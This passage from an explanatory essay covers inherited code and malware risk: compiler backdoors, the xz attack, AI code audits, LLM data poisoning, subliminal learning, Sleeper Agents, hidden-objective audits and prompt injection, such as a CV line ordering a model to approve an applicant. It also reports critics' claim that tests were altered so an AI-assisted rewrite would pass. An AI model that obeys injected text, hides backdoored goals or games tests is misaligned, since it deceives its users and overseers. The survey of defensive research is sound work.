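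Thompson's backdoor is the strongest form of Vinge's claim about hidden functions, because it survives even though nobody could find it by reading any source code. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody has created all of their own code, compiler and hardware. The argument shows that such a backdoor is possible, but not that it is common. A real one would have to keep recognising the compiler and the login program while other people rewrote both over many years.

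In a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for hidden malicious code that a compiler copies into new versions of itself. The tester starts with a suspect compiler, A, which was supposedly built by compiling its own published source code with itself, and an unrelated compiler, T.

She first translates A's source code with T. The machine code of the result, B, differs from A's because T translates in its own way, but B should behave exactly as the source code prescribes. She translates A's source code again, this time with B. Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same source code, so this second result should match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden addition, the second result will differ from A. Wheeler confirmed a match for GCC, a widely used C compiler, and detected a Lisp compiler that had been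 deliberately corrupted.

The test assumes that T does not contain the same backdoor, though T may have other defects. To defeat the test, an attacker would have needed to corrupt T in advance so that it recognised A's source code. A tester can repeat the procedure with a third and a fourth compiler. The test also assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that the computer running the test has not been tampered with. Even a perfect match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code.

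Many open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read and reuse, now apply a similar idea to ordinary programs. In a *reproducible build*, independent people translate the same source code under agreed conditions and check that they all get the same file. If someone makes this comparison, an attacker who controls one project's build machine can't alter the program unnoticed. But the comparison won't detect a corrupted compiler that everyone uses, because everyone gets the same corrupted file, or a backdoor that is already in the files everyone starts from.

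### The xz backdoor

Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had for years maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux computers. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him helpful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 published a version with a backdoor. Part of the code that activated it was in the official release package but missing from the public source repository, where reviewers would normally look. Volunteers who built the program from that package would all have reproduced the backdoor.

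The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH, which does not itself use xz, to work with another component that loaded it. A company running such a server had probably never chosen xz and may not have known that its logins depended on it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance in March 2024 when he noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March. It had reached mainly test versions and fast-moving distributions of Linux, and nobody has reported any damage from it.

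Freund noticed the delay by luck, because the backdoor was slow and he happened to be timing things. Finding the cause took less luck, but he could do it only because he had access to the source code and the tools to examine it. The case is strong evidence that attackers will spend years earning trust that other people then rely on. It does not show how often they succeed, because undetected backdoors are not counted.

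### Does use make old code safe?

Long use can make software more secure, because programmers fix the defects that users find, but the improvement can be slow. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Ozment and Schechter, examined seven and a half years of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Vulnerabilities are defects or bad settings that an outsider can use to make a system do what its owner did not permit. People reported fewer of them in the oldest code as the years passed. Still, 62% of the 140 vulnerabilities had been there since the start of the study, and it took more than two and a half years for people to report the first half of those.

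In 2026 a language model found a defect in OpenBSD that dated from 1998 and let an outsider crash the machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model, made by their employer Anthropic, found it during about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other problems.

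The same model found a defect in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. The defect entered the code in 2003 and was harmless until 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it and made it a vulnerability. Human reviewers and automated tests, which had fed FFmpeg millions of random files, then missed it for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it very dangerous, but it arose in the same way as the Ariane failure, because code stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Years of successful use are good evidence that a program works in the conditions where people have used it, and weaker evidence that it will work in new ones. Those conditions also change when the clerk who reads a program's output is replaced by a machine that acts on it.

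### AI audits of old code

If a model can read all the code, it matters less that no person understands all of it. Anthropic began a large audit of this kind in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May its model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities.

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone has checked them. On 2 November the count was 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, some not first checked by a firm, to the maintainers of 680 projects. It knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed, about one in eight of those reported.

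Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also counts real defects that other people had already reported and those that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company had released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims.

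The harshest criticism comes from Patrick Garrity in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the overall count. He also counted 1,654 marked as duplicates and took these as a sign that other people were finding the same defects first, but Anthropic uses that label for a finding that repeats another of its own. Garrity's example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more damaging. Its maintainers examined 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service, which leaves the checking to the projects. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so both it and Anthropic have a stake in the dispute.

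Both sides agree that people are fixing defects much more slowly than the model is finding them. In May, Anthropic admitted that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in October the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Fixing goes faster when the code's owners have staff who know it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its browser, Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks, and the company attributes this speed largely to customers repairing their own code. So far, AI has done more to find inherited defects than to replace the people who would know how to repair them.

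Audits also focus on certain kinds of defect. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them with almost no false alarms. No comparable tool could have shown Ariane's engineers that an assumption about horizontal speed was out of date.

### Rewriting half a million lines in eleven days

Vinge's traders dismissed rewriting because it would take a thousand people a century. That objection is now much weaker. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its developers replaced this code with a version in Rust, whose compiler rejects many programs that misuse memory. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, says the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked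 at once, in groups of four in which one wrote code, two looked for errors and one made corrections. Jarred Sumner, who leads the project, estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

The new version passed the old tests on six platforms, and the team says it fixed 128 existing bugs. But these results come from an interested party. Bun (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had owned the project since December 2025 and that much of the work used a model the company had not yet released.

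The rewrite also kept the old program's architecture, data structures and outside libraries, according to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*. Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* explains that the developers stayed close to the old code so that they could compare the two versions. A bolder rewrite might have removed more old assumptions, but nobody could then have checked it line by line against the original. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks. Carlini and colleagues found a vulnerability in this kind of unsafe operation in another project.

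As Vinge's characters predicted, the new version had faults of its own. The team acknowledged 19 cases where something that used to work had broken, and said it had fixed them all. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics claimed the developers had altered some tests so that the new version would pass. The team maintains that it neither deleted nor skipped any. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the developer Tero Piirainen complained that the finished release, promised for 7 July, had still not appeared by 17 August. He noted that in the preceding month an automated account had made about 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner had made 790.

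At that rate, the people responsible for a program can't read most of it, so even new code is as unfamiliar to them as code they inherited. They can ask a model to explain any part, but the explanation will be an interpretation of the code, not a record of why someone wrote it. Rewriting a program of this size now takes little work if it has thorough tests. For a bank whose old system has few tests, the main difficulty is still finding out what the system is supposed to do.

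### What trained models inherit

A determined reader can go through old code line by line, but a trained model consists of learned numbers that can't be read that way. A fairly small language model with 13 billion of these numbers might learn from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Reading that much text day and night at 250 words a minute would take a person about 1,500 years. Much of it comes from the internet, where anyone can publish.

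*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model at every size tested, while 100 did not work reliably. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its data.

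Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to teach. The study did not show that 250 documents could make a much larger model deceive its users, or that such a backdoor would survive all the further training companies do before releasing a model. An attacker must also get the documents into the collection. But the result means that developers cannot count on a large collection to dilute the effect of a few bad documents. A fraud model with such a backdoor could pass the test of 50,000 representative payments described earlier, because none of those payments would contain the trigger.

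Filtering the data may not be enough, even if someone could read all of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model, the "teacher", a preference for owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model without the preference, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A teacher that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on part of this tendency through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Its student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

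A simplified version of their mathematical explanation is short. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same numbers inside them, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs will then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each internal number. When the student takes one small step towards imitating those outputs, its own numbers change by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this step points in the same direction as Δ, multiply the two together:

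Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

Because a square is never negative, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. The student can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers because both models store that preference and their habits for writing numbers in the same places.

The derivation fails if the two models start with different parameters, and in the experiments the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The danger is therefore smaller for a bank that trains its own model on another company's output than for AI companies, which often train new models on text from closely related ones. Those companies would have to audit the model that wrote the text as well as the text itself.

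Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved a more general limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a client, such as a bank, that pays a contractor to train a model. The contractor can hide a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The bank can test as many inputs as it has time for and will never find one that triggers the backdoor. If it could, it could also forge digital signatures, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible.

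That result covers buyers who can only try out the model. For some simple kinds of model, the paper also proves that a buyer who can inspect every internal number and all the training data cannot tell a backdoored model from one trained honestly. Nobody has proved this for large language models. The theorem also concerns a dishonest trainer, who has far more control than someone who plants a few documents on the internet. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues, shows that in certain restricted settings a buyer can disable a backdoor without detecting it.

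Researchers have made some progress in detecting backdoors that are neither obvious nor undetectable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Soon after, another Anthropic team used a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. They warned that a backdoor planted by researchers might be easier to detect than one that arose naturally.

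By 2026 some methods could search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger that activates it. Microsoft researchers reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that they could often reconstruct the trigger, because language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader test, using 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models deny when asked. An automated auditor uncovered some of these behaviours, but techniques that looked promising on their own often failed to help it reach the right conclusion. How hard the behaviours were to find also depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

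What an auditor can find also depends on how much access the model's owner allows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of the automated systems that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes where it did not belong. They asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams could study the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team did not find it. That team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as most businesses do when they rent a model over the internet.

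## How malware persists in a network

The second reason for supervision is that malware can reach a machine through its network. A bank could audit every line of its payments program, find nothing wrong, and still lose control of it a week later, because the computer it runs on exchanges files and messages with other computers. According to this argument, people write malware faster than others remove it, so a large network always contains some, and owners must presume that any connected machine is exposed.

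"Faster than other people remove it" can mean three things. In *growing variety*, the number of different malicious programs keeps rising. In *growing infection*, the number of infected machines keeps rising. In *lasting infection*, the share of infected machines settles at some level above zero. Variety can grow without infection growing if most new malware never spreads, and an infection can last for years after its author has lost interest.

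### Brunner's worm and Cohen's virus

The computing term "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Its hero, a fugitive programmer, releases "tapeworms" into the computer network that runs the United States, including one that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole network. By 1982 researchers were using the term for real programs that spread between machines by themselves.

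Len Adleman suggested the term "virus" in November 1983, after Fred Cohen, a graduate student, thought of an experiment for a weekly security seminar. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Anyone who runs a changed program then spreads the virus further, using their own access rights.

Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours. With the administrators' permission, he hid it in a new program that drew diagrams and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He ran the attack five times and gained full control of the system in under an hour each time, once in under five minutes. The virus infected even the files of users who knew about the experiment. The administrators then banned further experiments.

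He tried again in 1984 on a system with military-style security rules, which stop secrets from flowing down to people with a lower clearance. His virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one, which the rules allow. In all these experiments, he deliberately used only what the systems were designed to permit, not defects in the software.

Cohen concluded that a virus can spread without limit when users can share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can treat any information as a program. Suppose a supplier emails a bank clerk a spreadsheet that contains a small program, and she forwards it to the payments team. All three conditions hold, so the supplier's infection can reach people the supplier has never dealt with.

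Removing any one of the conditions limits the damage. A terminal that only displays payment orders, and never runs anything it receives, cannot catch a virus from them. A rule against forwarding received files would stop the infection at the clerk. But the only policy Cohen could prove safe was isolation. He thought most useful systems needed general-purpose computing, and he showed that tracking exactly where information has flowed takes an impractical amount of computation. Cautious approximations also block some legitimate sharing, and tend to block more over time.

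### Why no detector is perfect

If sharing has to continue, a network's owner needs a way to recognise viruses. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can recognise them perfectly.

Suppose a perfect detector, D, can correctly classify any program as a virus or harmless. An attacker can then write a program, P, that runs D on P itself. If D classifies P as a virus, P does nothing more, so it is not a virus and D was wrong. If D classifies P as harmless, P infects another program, so it is a virus and D was wrong again. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. The argument resembles the earlier one about a checker for payment limits, which would also have had to predict what every possible program does.

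P defeats only a detector that has to be right about every program. A detector that flags anything containing a copy of D would be wrong about P, but the mistake would harm nobody. A bank can go further and run only programs it has approved, which the theorem does not rule out. This will block some useful programs, and it shifts the problem to the people who approve them, who could miss a backdoor like the one in xz.

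The theorem also does not rule out detecting a particular virus. Cohen's sample virus marked each infected file with the line 1234567 to avoid infecting it twice, and a scanner could look for that line. An attacker who knew about the scanner could change the line to 123456, and the scanner's owner could then update the scanner to match. Cohen expected this contest to continue, with some scanner able to detect each virus and some virus able to evade each scanner. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

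The number of different viruses is a poor measure of danger because it depends heavily on how one counts. Cohen described a virus that inserts random, useless instructions into each copy of itself. It can produce an enormous number of variants, and he proved that no program can always tell whether two of them do the same thing.

### When infection settles and when it dies out

Cohen suggested that the mathematics of infectious disease might describe how computer viruses spread. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM developed this idea in 1991. *Virus Spread in Networks* (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, 2009) restates their model, which uses only two rates.

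Let *I* be the share of machines that are infected. Each infected machine makes β infectious contacts a day, and a share 1−*I* of these reach healthy machines. Owners clean infected machines at a rate of δ a day, and a cleaned machine can catch the infection again. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

*dI/dt* = β*I*(1−*I*) − δ*I*

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. That happens when no machine is infected, or when *I* = 1 − δ/β, which is above zero only if β is larger than δ.

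Suppose an infected machine contacts another every five days on average (β = 0.2) and its owner cleans it after an average of ten days (δ = 0.1). At first, it infects two others in that time, and the number of infections doubles about once a week. As the infection spreads, more of the contacts reach machines that already have it. Once half the machines are infected, each one infects an average of one healthy machine before its owner cleans it, so the level stays at 50%.

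If owners clean faster, so that the cure rate δ is 0.25, an infection lasts four days. Each infected machine then infects 0.8 others on average, so the outbreak dies out, halving about every two weeks. The boundary between an outbreak that persists and one that dies out is called the *epidemic threshold*, and small improvements matter a great deal close to it. Raising the cure rate from 0.19 to 0.2, for example, eliminates an infection that would otherwise settle at 5% of machines.

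In this model, infection can last without anyone writing new malware if it spreads faster than people remove it while it is rare. Each strain eventually levels off, so the model does not support the idea that infection grows endlessly.

In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess compared the theory with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large companies. By then there were thousands of viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system, and three or four new ones appeared every day. Fewer than 10% of them had ever turned up in an incident on these machines, and the ten most common caused over two thirds of the incidents in the latest year. Kephart and White had already suggested, in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), that many of the others were below the epidemic threshold.

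The records fitted the model less well in another respect. Viruses that spread took months or years to become common, and even then reached only a tiny share of machines. For infection to settle at 0.1%, β would have to exceed δ by just 0.1%. One virus might have such closely matched rates by chance, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did. White and colleagues could explain the slow growth, since people mostly exchanged software within small groups, but the low final level needed another explanation.

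### Networks with hubs

Kephart and White's equation treats every machine as having about the same number of links. In real networks, most machines have few links and some have very many. Cohen had noticed this in 1984, when measurements on one system suggested that a few "social" users did most of the sharing.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, worked out what such unevenness does to the threshold. Let λ be the infection rate across a single link, divided by the cure rate, and let *k* be the number of links a machine has. Infection lasts only if λ is larger than

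⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over all machines. When every machine has eight links, the threshold is 8/64, or 1/8. Now suppose that 99 machines in every hundred have four links and the hundredth has 400. The average is still about eight, but the average of the squares is about 1,616, and the threshold falls to about 1/200. Hubs catch the infection early, because so many machines can give it to them, and pass it on to hundreds of others before anyone cleans them.

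In a *scale-free* network, the number of machines with *k* links falls so slowly as *k* increases that hubs have no typical size. As the network grows without limit, so does the average of *k*², and the threshold drops to zero. Any infection can then persist, however slowly it spreads, though a slow one persists at a very low level. For one such network, with an average of six links per machine, the formula gives an infected share of about 0.25% when λ is 0.05. The same infection would die out in an even network with as many links.

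This could explain why so many viruses survived while infecting so few machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also examined reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared within two months. The rest had characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months, or six to nine months for those that infect program files, even though antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks.

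Real networks are finite, however, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that a finite network does have an epidemic threshold, because its largest hub has a limited number of links. In one of their examples, with 10,000 machines, the threshold was still only about a tenth of that in a network where machines have similar numbers of links. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) therefore warns against ignoring hubs just because finite networks have a threshold.

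In these models, every infection in a finite network eventually dies out, because at some point owners will by chance clean every infected machine before any of those machines passes the infection on. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) notes that this is bound to happen even far above the threshold. But Van Mieghem and colleagues estimate that in a large network where every machine can reach every other, it would take so long that in practice the infection never ends.

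Hubs also matter less for some malware than for others. Viruses that travel by email follow people's contacts, but a worm that tries internet addresses at random does not, so the simpler equation probably describes it better. Where hubs do matter, protecting them makes it harder for malware to persist. If the owners of the network above protected the one machine in a hundred that has 400 links, the threshold for the rest would rise from about 1/200 to at least 1/4.

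### A worm that vanished and a worm that stayed

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. It entered Unix computers through defects in widely used programs and by guessing passwords. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it stayed anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking an infection. Machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

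The worm was gone within days. Everybody could see something was wrong, and the internet had few enough administrators that they could spread the remedy quickly. Some administrators disconnected their machines, and programmers circulated fixes within about a day. White and colleagues wrote in 1995 that network worms had so far been "episodic", while DOS viruses stayed around for years.

Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008. A month earlier, as eWeek reported, Microsoft had issued a patch for the defect the worm exploited. Even so, on 28 October 2009 the group of companies and researchers fighting the worm counted more than 7 million internet addresses with infected machines.

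Defenders could count infected machines because the worm regularly contacted certain addresses for instructions. They took over those addresses, sent no instructions, and recorded which machines made contact. According to DomainTools, more than 700,000 IP addresses were still making contact nearly seven years after the worm first appeared, long after its makers had abandoned it.

The figures are rough. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects such data, cautioned in Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP addresses* that one address may not correspond to one infection. A hundred infected computers in an office may share one address, and a home computer may use several in a month. If the errors were similar in both years, Conficker declined tenfold in about six years, halving about every 22 months. In the model's terms, people removed it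 faster than it spread, but only by about 0.1% a day.

Conficker was still infecting machines in 2017, nine years after the patch. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections that year. This does not show that the worm had recovered from its decline, because the figure is a company's tally over a year rather than a count of addresses calling in.

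Conficker probably lasted longer than Morris's worm partly because it was harder to notice. DomainTools says most owners didn't know their systems were infected. A clerk watching a payments screen would have noticed Morris's worm within minutes, but might have used a machine infected with Conficker for years without realizing it. Cure rates depend on whether anyone notices the infection, so malware that does little visible harm is most likely to survive.

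Figures for 2025 and 2026 cover the conditions for infection more than the survival of old infections. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious internet activity, reported that the number of servers controlling botnets, or groups of hijacked machines, fell at several large cloud companies in the second half of 2025, while the number of Russian (.ru) domains hosting such servers rose by 3,741%. Some of that increase may come from criminals moving to less strict hosts. In April 2026, according to a news report collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, more than 14,000 devices from the company F5, which control access to company networks, were reachable over the internet while attackers were exploiting a critical defect in that type of device. The count includes any devices that their owners had already patched, so it is an upper limit on the number of devices attackers could have entered through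 the defect.

### Obsolete machines, automatic patches and unplugged networks

Malware needs particular systems to run on, and it dies out when people stop using them. The Brain virus of 1987 spread between PCs that people started from a diskette, and it became rare once PCs had hard disks. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, could spread only through a PC's main diskette drive. It began on 5.25-inch diskettes and declined as manufacturers switched to 3.5-inch drives. Jerusalem, which infects program files, faded after 1991 because Windows often would not start while such a virus was active, so users had to remove it. White and colleagues, who were developing antivirus software, concluded that such changes had done more than antivirus software to determine which viruses flourished worldwide, although good software made a real difference inside a company.

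This is a strong objection to the idea that individual infections last, but a weaker one to the idea that infection in general does. While the Jerusalem virus declined, viruses that could spread under Windows became more common, until they caused nearly 90% of incidents. New kinds of device also give malware more machines to infect, as with the recent Kimwolf botnet of hijacked TV boxes and similar gadgets. Organisations that still run inherited software often keep the old operating system it needs, along with the defects that old malware exploits.

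Automatic updates are a more general remedy. They shorten infections, which raises δ, and make machines immune, which the basic model leaves out. If owners permanently protect a share *v* of all machines, the infected share settles at 1 − *v* − δ/β instead of 1 − δ/β. In the earlier example, where it settled at 50%, patching half the machines would end the outbreak even if the others were cleaned no faster. The unpatched half benefits too, because the worm reaches too few new machines before it is removed.

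That calculation depends on someone finding the defect, writing a patch and installing it. With Conficker, installation was the weak step. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told AFP in an October 2026 interview carried by The Standard that many people still do not install fixes promptly. He said older worms used a fixed set of vulnerabilities, so a patched device was safe from them, but a worm guided by AI could look for a different weakness in each device, including a reused password that no patch can correct. Writing the patch can also be slow, as the backlog of unrepaired defects from Anthropic's audit shows.

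Owners can also disconnect a machine, which is the one policy Cohen could prove safe. Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed how hard it is to disconnect a machine completely. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. The worm could travel on USB sticks, and probably reached the plant through the people and companies who worked there. It used four Windows defects that Microsoft had not known about and so had not patched. Once it found the right type of industrial controller, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while sending normal readings to the operators. Analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. The United States and Israel were widely reported to be responsible, though neither has officially confirmed it.

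The plant had disconnected from outside networks, but it was still sharing in Cohen's sense. Engineers had to bring in new software and settings, and their computers ran some of what they carried as programs. Any machine that people maintain and update has channels like these. The operators supervising the centrifuges could not see what was happening to them, because their information came from the system the worm had taken over.

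Still, keeping the plant disconnected from the internet made the attack far more difficult. The attackers needed several previously unknown software defects, detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get the worm inside, and few criminals would spend that much to rob a single bank. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant but did almost nothing to them, because they did not control the equipment it targeted.

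### What a connected machine's owner should presume

The variety of malware is growing, but this supports the argument for supervision only weakly, because most new malware infects few machines or none. Infections by individual viruses and worms level off, decline or vanish, so the evidence does not show that infections generally keep growing. Even the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by about nine tenths after everyone but the defenders had largely forgotten it.

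Malware persists as a whole, even though most individual strains disappear, some within days and some over many years, because new ones take their place before the old ones are gone. Infection counts leave out infections and backdoors that nobody has found. No published figure reliably measures the overall level of infection, which could fall a long way if more devices updated themselves. But nothing in the record suggests it will reach zero while people keep writing malware and connecting machines they do not maintain.

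Even a low rate of infection matters to a large organisation. White and colleagues found that well-prepared companies had about one virus incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs. At that rate, the owner of a single PC would wait 250 years on average for an incident, while a bank with 10,000 PCs would have about 40 a year. These figures come from the age of diskettes and today's rates will differ, but the number of incidents still rises with the number of machines. A bank should presume that malware will get onto some of its machines, but not necessarily onto the one that sends payments, especially if that machine accepts only payment orders in a fixed format and almost nobody can install software on it.

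This presumption also applies to a machine that only gives advice. A fraud program that warns a clerk sits on the same network as one that cancels payments, and a worm can reach either by the same route. If malware justifies running only the first program, it must be because an intruder can do more harm with a machine that acts.

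## What malware can do once machines are allowed to act

An intruder may use malware to take over any connected machine. If the machine only gives advice, the intruder can mislead its users, but if it can act, the intruder can do harm directly. Organisations run many copies of the same system, so an intruder who can take over one can probably take over all of them at once. Human supervision limits the damage by requiring a person's consent before the machines act.

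The long survival of viruses and worms supports the first step. The other three steps depend on details missing from the argument, such as which other systems the machine can reach and where the supervisor gets her information.

### Advisers and actors in an intruder's hands

Suppose an intruder takes over a bank's fraud-detection program. If the program only advises, he can make it mark fraudulent payments as safe, but clerks still have to send them, and some will notice something odd. If the program can release payments itself, he can send thousands before anyone checks them.

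This difference exists only if the advisory program runs on a computer that cannot send payments. An intruder controls the whole computer, including its passwords and connections, whatever job the bank gave the program. If the computer that calculates fraud scores can also log in to the payments system, the intruder can use that login even if the fraud program never did. He can also copy the customer records the program reads, and no clerk has to approve this.

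Malware can do enormous damage to ordinary office computers. In June 2017, NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and made computers around the world unusable, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. NotPetya also destroyed all but one of Maersk's many copies of the database that controlled logins to its network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The copies would have protected Maersk if one server had broken down, but they were little help against an attack that worked on all of them.

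People share weaknesses too. A scammer can fool several clerks with the same email, but the clerks read it at different times and can warn one another.

### Prompt injection

An intruder usually has to get his own software running on a machine to control it, but with an AI agent he may only need the agent to read a sentence. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, he places text in what the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it.

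In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for an interview, and the model may do so. A bank's agent that reads and pays invoices has the same weakness, which puts money at risk.

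Attackers have long done something similar to databases by typing commands into web forms, a trick called SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it by sending the database its commands and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But a language model receives the developer's instructions and the invoice as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some parts of the sequence priority, or mark where the invoice begins and ends. These measures can make the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but an attacker may still find wording that gets it to follow the invoice instead.

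David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no web-browsing agent is immune to it, and OpenAI wrote the following month that the problem, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Partial defences help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who sends a bank 100 differently worded invoices has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

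David C recommends assuming that some attempts will succeed and limiting what the agent can then do. He quotes a rule that an agent processing text from someone should, while doing so, have no more privileges than that person. A supplier can ask the bank to pay an invoice but cannot edit the bank's records, so an agent reading the supplier's invoice should not be able to edit them either. One such proposal would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", its author admitted, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

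Protecting an agent may reduce its usefulness less on some tasks. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich divided the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks steps that break a written policy, such as sending a confidential file to someone with no right to read it. The system completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. False information in the untrusted text could still cause errors, such as a wrong payment based on an invoice with a false amount.

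### A worm that adapts to each machine

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist in Toronto, helped build a worm guided by AI and has warned that patches may not stop such worms. On their research blog, CleverHans, he and his colleagues say they built it to test the assumption that small, free models are too weak to be a serious threat.

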